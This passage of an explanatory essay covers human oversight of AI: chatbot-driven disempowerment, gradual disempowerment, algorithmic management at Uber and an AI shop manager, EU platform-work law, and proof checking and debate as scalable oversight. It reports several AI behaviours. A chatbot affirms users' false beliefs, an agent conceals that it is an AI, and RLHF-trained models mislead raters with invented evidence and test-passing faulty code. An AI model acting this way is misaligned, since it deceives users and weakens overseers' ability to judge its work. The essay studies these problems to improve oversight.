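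His evidence is strongest for risk scores and similar tools, the main systems governments used when he wrote. It also includes an exception, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors.

### Supervising more than one answer at a time

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of this criticism. They agree that supervision fails easily and can create an illusion of control if supervisors have responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They reply that organisations can design supervision better, starting by giving specific people the training, time and authority to do it.

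They also divide the work between people who see different things. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer might look for a gradual decline in accuracy over thousands of reports, and a compliance officer can insist on retraining. The designer may notice that the software has started missing bleeding in older patients even if no single report looks suspicious.

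Gaube and colleagues judge supervision by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having, which is a good answer to part of the evidence from Vaccaro and colleagues. If missing a brain haemorrhage is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, a doctor should act on warning signs that would not justify a reversal in the yes-or-no example. But Gaube and colleagues propose a framework and do not test whether hospitals that adopt it catch more errors.

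Evidence supports some simpler changes. Green mentions experiments in which people did better if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI did different parts of a task. They did not randomly assign tasks to these arrangements, so something else about those tasks may explain the difference.

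### Handing decisions over

In everyday use, people often start by asking the machine what to do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful forms of this habit in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentic, or their actions do not match their values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest might come to believe that the land is only scrub. Or the person might know it is a forest but let the AI talk them out of caring about it. Or the person might care about the forest but submit an AI-written comment that doesn't express their view.

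Asking for help does not by itself count as disempowerment under this definition. A driver who forgets how to navigate by the stars because GPS is available has lost a skill without being disempowered, and patients often have good reason to defer to a doctor. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had Claude models rate each conversation on a scale from none to severe.

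Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common kind, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of use. The researchers calculate that if there were 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for distorted beliefs alone.

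Users usually proposed the false beliefs themselves and Claude enthusiastically agreed, sometimes confirming that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Other users asked for complete messages to send to a partner and instructions on when to send them. Some later regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted in ways that did not match their values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

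Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment positively more often than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Training a model directly on such ratings could therefore teach it to encourage dependence. The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's ordinary reward models on 360 invented prompts, and selecting the answers it scored highest neither increased nor reduced the problem much.

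Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. This may reflect a change in who gives ratings. As models make fewer basic mistakes, people have fewer reasons to complain about them, and conversations about personal problems make up a larger share of those rated. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether individual people became more dependent. The AI's severity ratings were usually close to those of human reviewers, but the main measure of agreement leniently counted ratings one level apart on a four-level scale as a match.

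In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so most were not turning to AI because they had nobody else. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to seek such a friend. The survey doesn't show how often people follow AI advice against their own judgment.

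### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could permanently lose control over society by handing work and judgment to AI in many small steps. They called this gradual disempowerment. The argument applies even if the machines have no purposes of their own, unlike Wiener's comparison of a machine to a clever slave who directs his master.

One argument starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages loses money if its citizens are too ill or badly educated to work, and it also depends on them to staff its offices and army. This gives it a practical reason to provide clinics and schools, as well as a democratic one. If machines did most of the work and the government taxed their owners instead, it would lose much less by neglecting ordinary citizens.

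Competition could drive the change even if nobody wanted the result. A company that waits for human approval may lose customers to a faster rival that doesn't. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the argument that people would lose their jobs and their role in economic decisions, that AI would produce much of their culture, and that government would become effective but undemocratic. Losses in one area could make it harder to resist losses in another.

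Sharma and colleagues suggest this might begin when people compete with others who use AI, which will probably happen before they compete with independent AI systems. If the people using AI let its judgments replace their own and still get more done, work that does not reflect human values could spread simply because it is efficient.

### Would people really lose control?

An essay on the Alignment Forum, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, argues that the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment depend either on misaligned AI, which doesn't act as people intend, or on a few people gaining power over everyone else. People would still own companies and other assets after wages disappeared. If AI systems received no wages, all income would go to human owners, who could have capable AI invest it for them. Governments could also tax whatever AI systems earned.

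According to the essay, it is hard to see how the leaders of governments and AI companies could lose control if their AI were honest, because the AI would warn them and there would be few enough leaders to coordinate. It adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

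Supporters of the original argument reply that property is only as secure as the government that protects it. Workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but people who live entirely on investments can't. Supporters add that formal authority may mean little, since British officials still collect taxes in the King's name although he has almost no say over them. One critic answers that British kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

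The objection about ownership is persuasive against the claim that everyone would lose power. It offers much less reassurance to the majority, who own little, and the essay accepts that power could become highly concentrated. So the warning that institutions might stop needing people still applies to most of the population.

Jedlička instead criticises these scenarios for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. He expects people to notice what is happening, organise and resist, and thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself cause major social conflict. His historical examples show that societies can change how they use a technology, but not that resistance would succeed this time. Strikes work because employers need workers. If that need disappears, people would have to resist while they still had some bargaining power.

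### What to measure over time

A person who accepts all of an AI's advice can get the same average score as one who makes equal numbers of good and bad corrections. To tell these two apart, researchers could give people advice containing known errors and record separately how often they accept wrong answers and reject right ones. They would need to repeat the test each year with current models. If people accepted a growing share of the wrong answers as the models improved, that would be good evidence that human approval was becoming a formality.

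Researchers would have to follow the same people for months to measure delegation. Participants could write down what they would do before asking the AI, and say later whether they stood by their final decision. If they changed their decisions more often over time, that would be harmless as long as they remained satisfied and the results were better. It would be more worrying if they increasingly stopped forming their own views, or came to regret following advice on things they cared about.

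Testing the argument about institutions requires different data. Economists already measure the share of national income that goes to workers, and could track how much government revenue depends on wages and how many people own substantial assets. Political scientists could compare these figures with how closely government policy follows public opinion. The argument would gain support if governments became less responsive where they depended less on workers, especially if the change in revenue came first. If governments remained just as responsive after workers' share of income fell a long way, the argument's central claim would look doubtful. The critics' answer would be more reassuring for people who now depend on their wages if many people owned substantial assets.

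## Machines that direct and monitor people at work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers, and it is the clearest way in which machines already oversee people. Uber's software, for example, decides which trips to offer drivers and how much those trips pay. Drivers have less choice about this software than people have about a chatbot's advice, which they can ignore, at least in principle. Companies give the software authority over their workers, so it does not need the superior intelligence by which Turing expected machines to take control.

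The software collects data about a worker and uses them to assign tasks, rate performance or impose penalties. The worker adapts, and the software then collects data on the changed behaviour and repeats the process.

### How common it is

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), which provides the first representative figures covering several countries. In the United States, 90% of firms used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

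The OECD asked about 15 uses, including drawing up work schedules, tracking people's location and keeping a leaderboard of their performance. More than three quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least ten of them. But the definition is very broad, because it includes software that records working time even if no program analyses the records, and the tools need not involve AI. Across all six countries, only 14% of firms had tools for penalising poor performance, compared with 23% for rewarding good performance.

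### An Uber driver in the loop

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) is a study of Uber carried out with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain the data companies hold on them. Using their data protection rights, 258 British drivers got copies of their records, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

Once a driver opens the app, Uber's systems record how long the driver spends waiting, driving to pick-ups and carrying passengers, and which offers the driver accepts. Passengers also rate the driver.

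The software then offers a trip and sets the pay. Fares in Britain used to depend on distance and time, and Uber kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 Uber began introducing dynamic pricing, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently. Both depend on the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation, and other factors Uber has not disclosed.

Drivers adapt by guessing what the software responds to. One driver described to Binns and colleagues getting no offers after turning down two: "Is the system trying to ignore me?" The driver felt it was safer to accept the next one, whether or not it suited. Binns and colleagues did not establish that refusals reduce later offers, but believing that they do is enough to change drivers' behaviour. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes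 Human Rights Watch research across a dozen countries in which drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. The records show that these trips were accepted, but not whether the driver was satisfied or afraid to refuse.

Penalties can also be automatic. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €825 million for how it deactivated European drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings, and a suspicion of fraud or a low rating led straight to deactivation, PPC Land reports. Signs of fraud included unnecessary detours, the Reuters reporter Sterling writes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber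 is appealing. It told Sterling that most suspensions were brief, that it had never automated permanent ones, and that only 126 European drivers had lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

### What happened to drivers' pay

Binns and colleagues calculated hourly pay before costs, such as fuel and insurance, in two ways. The first, which Uber uses, counts only the time spent carrying passengers or driving to collect them. The second, which a British employment tribunal used, also counts time spent waiting for a trip. The Supreme Court upheld the tribunal's view in 2021.

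| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| With waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

Pay for an hour of actual driving hardly fell. Dividing the second row by the first suggests that drivers earned money during about 60% of their time on the app before the change and about 53% afterwards. So most of the loss came from spending more of their time waiting. Uber doesn't pay for that time, so having too many drivers on the road costs it little.

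Uber's average share per fare is stable at 25%, as the company has said, but the median share rose to 29%, and the software took a larger share of expensive fares. Suppose Uber keeps 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £40 fare. Its average share per fare is still 25%, but it keeps £15.50 of the £50 total, or 31%. Taking a larger share of expensive fares helps explain how Uber's revenue per driver-hour, after paying the driver, could rise by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70, although the earlier period included the pandemic.

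Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Those who kept up their earnings tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered.

The researchers also tested whether experience still helped drivers predict their pay. They trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested them on another's, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that dynamic pricing made drivers' knowledge much less useful. However, models trained on 2016 and 2017 scored 0.68 and 0.79 on 2023, which is hard to explain if the old patterns had disappeared. Unstable models may account for much of the drop. By 2024, the previous year's trips again predicted pay well.

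The figures on how Uber splits fares are strong evidence, because they come from the company's own records. The reason drivers waited longer is less clear. The number of drivers and the demand for rides were changing too, and drivers with complaints may have been more likely to volunteer their data. Binns and colleagues don't claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay.

Evidence on output and health is weaker. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said the tools had improved their decisions, partly by giving them more information and autonomy. They were judging their own work, and the survey did not measure what their teams produced. About 27% of the managers said the tools did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health.

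### Which parts learn

Much of this software follows fixed rules. Uber used to calculate fares with a formula, and closing an account when its rating falls below some level only requires comparing two numbers. But the software has to estimate the chance that a passenger will cancel, presumably from past trips, so that part probably learns from outcomes.

Outsiders can't tell how much the rest of the pricing system learns. A self-taught version would try different rates of pay and keep those that brought in the most money. Its feedback would include which offers drivers accepted, and it could find the lowest pay each kind of driver would tolerate, even if no one at the company had written a rule to do so. The drivers' records neither show that Uber's system works this way nor rule it out.

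### Luna, the shop manager

AI agents, language models that can act by sending emails or spending money, have recently begun to manage people too. One called Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, runs a shop in San Francisco. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the safety startup Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit, which it has not yet done.

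Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. It sometimes told applicants it was an AI only if they asked, explaining that this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing". It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to work on the shopfront, and lost the staff rota the day after opening. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the harm to workers as real rather than potential, but an AI system wrote the reasoning for this.

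Andon Labs can overrule Luna. It formally employs the staff, guarantees their pay, and says it would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Its employees still approve significant purchases, Moneywise reports.

The limits of Luna's authority were clearest when a worker lost their job after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up the policy and assess the worker. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* adds that Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

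Saying that an AI fired someone would therefore be misleading. The lab had prompted the recommendation it then reviewed, so its review was not much of an independent check. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would have dismissed the worker much sooner.

Andon Labs has used the same approach at a café. To hire a barista, the lead agent posted the advertisement, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers, according to Fortune (2026). Petersson's company chose these businesses' goals and built in the protections for their workers, though he describes the businesses as having no human decision-makers.

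### Is software more consistent than a manager?

A fixed rule treats two workers with the same record in the same way, regardless of the manager's mood or friendships. Software also leaves records, which let Binns and colleagues reconstruct how Uber had split fares over several years. That would be much harder with a supervisor who handed out work by word of mouth. Managers in the OECD survey disagreed about whether the tools reduce bias. American managers commonly thought they did, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

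Consistency can also be unfair. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised riders, because its system reduced their access to shifts after they missed work for any reason, including illness or a strike. A manager could have asked the riders why they were absent.

When many employers use the same software, they make the same mistakes. Suppose ten managers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten do so is about six in a million. If they all rely on one program with the same cut-off, it is 30%. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026) describes a Stanford study of 4 million job applications that one company's algorithm had screened for 156 employers. The study found clear racial disparities, although the company's own audits had found no bias.

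Those audits had pooled results across employers, which can hide discrimination at individual employers. If the software accepted 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants at one employer, and the reverse at another of the same size, the combined rates would be equal.

The argument from consistency also applies mainly to fixed rules. Under dynamic pricing, two similar trips can pay different amounts, and Luna failed to apply a policy it had written itself. The case that software is fairer than a manager is strongest when its rules are simple and public and somebody has the authority to make exceptions.

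### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that use automated monitoring or decisions to organise paid work through an app or website. About 43 million people in the EU do such work. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone, the law will presume that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

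Its rules on software also protect people who are genuinely self-employed:

- Platforms must tell workers what their systems monitor, which main factors affect automated decisions, and how much weight each factor has.
- They may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or use data to predict whether workers will join a union or strike.
- At least every two years, they must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with the involvement of workers' representatives.
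- They must employ enough people to oversee the systems. These people need the training and authority to override a decision, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.
- Only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.

Workers must receive written reasons for such a decision by the day it takes effect. They can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated their rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. People who count as "business users" under an earlier EU law do not have these rights to reasons and review.

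The EU's general data protection law already banned purely automated decisions with serious effects, and the Dutch regulator fined Uber under it, but only six years after French drivers complained in 2020. A two-week limit would be far more useful to someone who has just lost their income.

The requirement for a human decision is harder to enforce, since people often approve a machine's output without examining it closely. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. A regulator could check for this problem by comparing how often staff reject the software's proposed suspensions with how often workers win their appeals. If staff rejected almost none and workers won half their appeals, staff would be approving suspensions without properly reviewing them.

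### Four countries met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a report for the Hungarian news site 444. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had introduced parts of it, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

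On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that miss such deadlines, and it fined Germany €34 million for missing one on a law protecting whistle-blowers. Unions fear that some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protections, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). The directive forbids governments from using it to justify weakening those protections.

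Even when every country has complied, the directive will apply only to platforms, not to ordinary warehouses or offices that track their staff with similar software. The EU's AI Act covers only tools that use AI. The OECD reports that European policymakers are debating wider rules on algorithmic management.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. The treaty covers both employees and the self-employed, according to Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists explanations and human review of significant automated decisions among the treaty's protections, but governments still have to ratify it.

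## Whether a person can judge work beyond their own ability

Staff who review an automatic suspension can usually understand the decision if they have enough time and information, but the supervisor of a more capable system may be unable to follow its work at all. Whether they can still judge it depends largely on the kind of work. Mathematics is the easiest case, because a program can check a proof that no person has read. Most other work has no such checker, and people often accept answers that merely look right. The best-studied remedy is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them.

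### A proof that three programs checked

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a proof, credited to an internal version of Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space. Spinning a globe moves most of its points but leaves the line through the poles in place, so that line is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator of a certain well-behaved kind has an invariant subspace, even in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles as ordinary space does. Claude constructed an operator that has none, apart from the trivial cases of the zero point and the whole space.

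The release includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions and the results already proved. This check requires no mathematical insight, and persuasive writing does not affect the result.

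*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an outside check by Go Check Yourself, whose auditors run a small website. They rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three checkers written in different programming languages. A bug in one checker could let a false proof through, but the proof would pass all three only if the other two had the same bug. The auditors also traced the 55,855 definitions and results on which the theorem depends. They found no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones and no use of "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a step without proof. When they tested one of the checkers by withholding an axiom that the proof needs, it correctly rejected the proof.

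Two preprints from 2023 argued for the opposite answer, so both must be wrong. Specialists can disagree for years about a proof written in ordinary prose, and a formal check can settle such a disagreement in hours.

### What people still have to check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians meant by the question. For the invariant subspace problem, a small slip in the statement could have made the result worthless. The statement had to concern Hilbert spaces, because mathematicians have had counterexamples for Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles, since the 1980s. It also had to require that the subspace is closed, meaning that it contains every point its own points approach. Without that requirement, Claude's claim would be false, since every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant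 subspace if the subspace need not be closed. Go Check Yourself expanded every definition in the statement and confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces and closed subspaces.

Reading the statement of a theorem is much less work than reading its proof, because the statement is usually far shorter. The person has to understand the question but doesn't have to be able to answer it.

People still need to check what the code proves, however. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. The Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, found that in about 38 of these the code did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI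 had never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that it had passed Lean could easily have thought so. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) adds that a collection of Lean files can also pass when its central theorem relies indirectly on a "sorry".

Mathematicians have found ways to make the remaining check more reliable. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) covers a theorem behind a well-known result in complexity theory, and describes how an author of the original paper helped to trace the formal statement back to Lean's most basic terms. When Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, a program compared Claude's statement of it with the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library (Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*). Using an existing statement is a good safeguard because its authors could not have adjusted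 it to suit a later proof.

Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis used the same safeguard, and it shows that people can check a proof without understanding it. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who ran most of the checks, said he had "no understanding of the proof, and nobody does", but he was more confident in it than in any other proof he had come across.

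In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to this way of doing mathematics. Nearly fifty years ago, with Alan Perlis, they argued that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read, criticised, generalised and absorbed it. They think a flood of machine-made proofs will use up the limited attention this process depends on and leave results that nobody understands. This is a serious objection to the idea that a verified proof completes the work of mathematics, but a much weaker one to relying on the result, since a supervisor who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can learn that from the checkers.

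Supervising most jobs is harder than checking a proof because few jobs can be specified as precisely as a theorem. Suppose a model designed the control software for a chemical plant and proved that the software was safe. The proof would be only as good as the definition of safety, and a person would have to notice if the definition left out some way for the plant to explode. Similarly, Wiener's bottle factory could have passed a formal check on its output target every day and still gone bankrupt.

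### When the experts' answers were wrong

Many technical questions have a definite answer but no formal proof. Examiners normally mark these by comparing a model's answer with an expert's, which works only if the expert is right.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a numerical answer that is hard to guess. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one, and specialists from neighbouring fields would need much longer. One problem requires a calculation about black holes in a four-dimensional spacetime, but the published method covers five dimensions. The solver has to adapt the equations and write a program that solves them without breaking down at certain awkward points.

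OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and a computer, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of less than $3 each. It scored lower in the first round of marking. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts about several answers they had marked wrong, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these, Astra's answers were right in every case.

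This is partly good news for supervisors, because experts who had solved these problems incorrectly could recognise their mistakes once they knew where the machine's answer differed from theirs. But nobody had the same reason to re-examine problems on which the expert and the machine agreed, so any mistake they shared would still be in the answer key.

The agents' mistakes also seem to have become harder to notice as the agents improved. Two weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them, which an expert would probably spot at once. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler errors, such as a wrong conclusion about how fast an infinite series converges. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that a supervisor can't count on a capable model's mistakes being obvious.

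### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Without an answer key or a proof checker, a supervisor has to read the work and form an opinion. Even experts can be mistaken about a proof they have read. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) mentions an earlier attempt that seemed likely to be correct until outside experts criticised it.

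Training on human ratings can make this problem worse. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text, or its solutions to programming problems. They compared answers from before and after the model was trained on human feedback. The training made people more likely to approve of the answers, but it didn't make the answers more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and by 18 on the programming task.

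The model learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try, though nobody had told it to mislead anyone. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one in the time they have, both get the same reward. Raters with more time would probably have caught more of the errors.

### How debate is supposed to help

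*AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes a remedy in which two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question. They take turns for a fixed number of rounds, each trying to expose mistakes in what the other has written, and then a person decides which was right. Training rewards the winner. A model that tries to mislead the judge therefore faces an equally capable opponent that can win by exposing the deception. The proposal relies on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

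The judge doesn't have to understand the whole argument, because the debaters can narrow it to a point the judge can check. Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, disagree about the total of a company's eight receipts. Alice says it is £300, and Bob says that is too high. In each round, Alice has to divide the disputed amount into two parts, and Bob chooses the part he thinks is wrong.

| Round | Alice's figures | True figures | Bob disputes |
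|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receipts 1–4: £140; receipts 5–8: £160 | £140; £140 | Receipts 5–8 |
| 2 | Receipts 5–6: £85; receipts 7–8: £75 | £85; £55 | Receipts 7–8 |
| 3 | Receipt 7: £20; receipt 8: £55 | £20; £35 | Receipt 8 |

The judge looks at receipt 8, sees £35, and rules for Bob. Apart from that, the judge only has to check in each round that Alice's two figures add up to the amount she is defending. If that amount is wrong and the figures add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong too, so Alice can't hide the error by dividing the receipts differently. With a million receipts, the debate would take 20 rounds, and the judge would still look at just one receipt.

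Irving and colleagues worked out how far this idea could go in principle. They assumed a judge who works in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single adviser gives this judge a written argument, the judge can settle problems in NP, the class where every correct "yes" has a proof short enough to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which researchers believe is far larger. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation took.

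Board games show where debate gets its extra power. Suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win within ten moves. A complete proof would need a good response to every possible reply by the opponent. If the opponent has 30 choices each time, there are about 590 trillion sequences of replies. In a debate, the model that answers "yes" plays as the first player, and the model that answers "no" plays as the second. If both play perfectly, the model with the right answer wins this single game, and the judge only needs to know the rules to see who won.

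The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real model has. It also assumes that the question can be divided down to a final step that the judge never gets wrong. The question of whether a new law would be fair, for example, may not divide that way.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the receipts example, Bob can add up any group of receipts, so he always knows which half to dispute. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a case where he can't check the parts this way. Alice presents a long argument for a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither debater can locate. Bob may have good reason to think the conclusion is false, but if the argument has 1,000 plausible steps and one mistake, a random guess has a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. To the judge, Bob seems to have lost. The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because an honest debater may need one.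 Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues solved part of this problem in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. The prover divides its claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives each a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a probability it considers wrong, and the debate continues from there. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't exploit the estimator's uncertainty. The method works only for claims whose truth doesn't depend on small errors in the supporting claims. Its guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a dishonest prover might still win on some of them.

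Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have since removed that last limitation for the same class of problems. In their protocol, Alice lists her supporting claims and says which are true. Bob can either dispute one or object that her argument is too sensitive, meaning that a few small errors would overturn it. If that objection is right, Alice loses.

Suppose everyone agrees to accept a scientific claim if most of the 99 studies on it are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim fails this test, at most 49 do, so she has misreported at least 17. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 26% chance of exposing her, and with a dozen random checks the chance rises to about 97%. Now suppose Alice says that only 50 studies meet the standard. A single bad one among them could reverse the result, so Bob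 would have to check all 50, and the rules let him object instead.

If the judge can't assess a single study directly, the debate moves to the claims within it. With three levels like the first one, Bob has at least a one in 64 chance of following the false claims to the lowest level. Repeating the debate about 190 times would catch a dishonest Alice with 95% probability, whereas checking everything would mean examining 99³, or about 970,000, of the smallest claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol could do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking for verdicts. To cover more kinds of problem, researchers would have to assume something about how people judge.

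The requirement for slack excludes a lot of important work. A mathematical proof fails if one step is false, so it is as sensitive as an argument can be. This matters little in mathematics, where a program can check every step. But a claim that software has no security holes is just as sensitive, because one hole makes it false, and often no program can check it. Supervisors would particularly want to be sure of such claims, and the best available theory of debate is little help with them.

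### When the judge makes mistakes

Theories of debate generally treat the person's verdict on the smallest claims as correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop that assumption. In their setup, a person questions one language model about a claim and runs a series of small checks. The person accepts the claim after enough successful checks and rejects it as soon as one fails.

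For example, a conference organiser may want to know whether a schedule produced by a model has any conflicts. The organiser picks requirements at random, such as a speaker's free hours or the size of a room, and compares them with fixed records. The model can't prepare for the checks because they are chosen at random. The organiser doesn't need to know how the model produced the schedule, because the checks concern the schedule and not the method.

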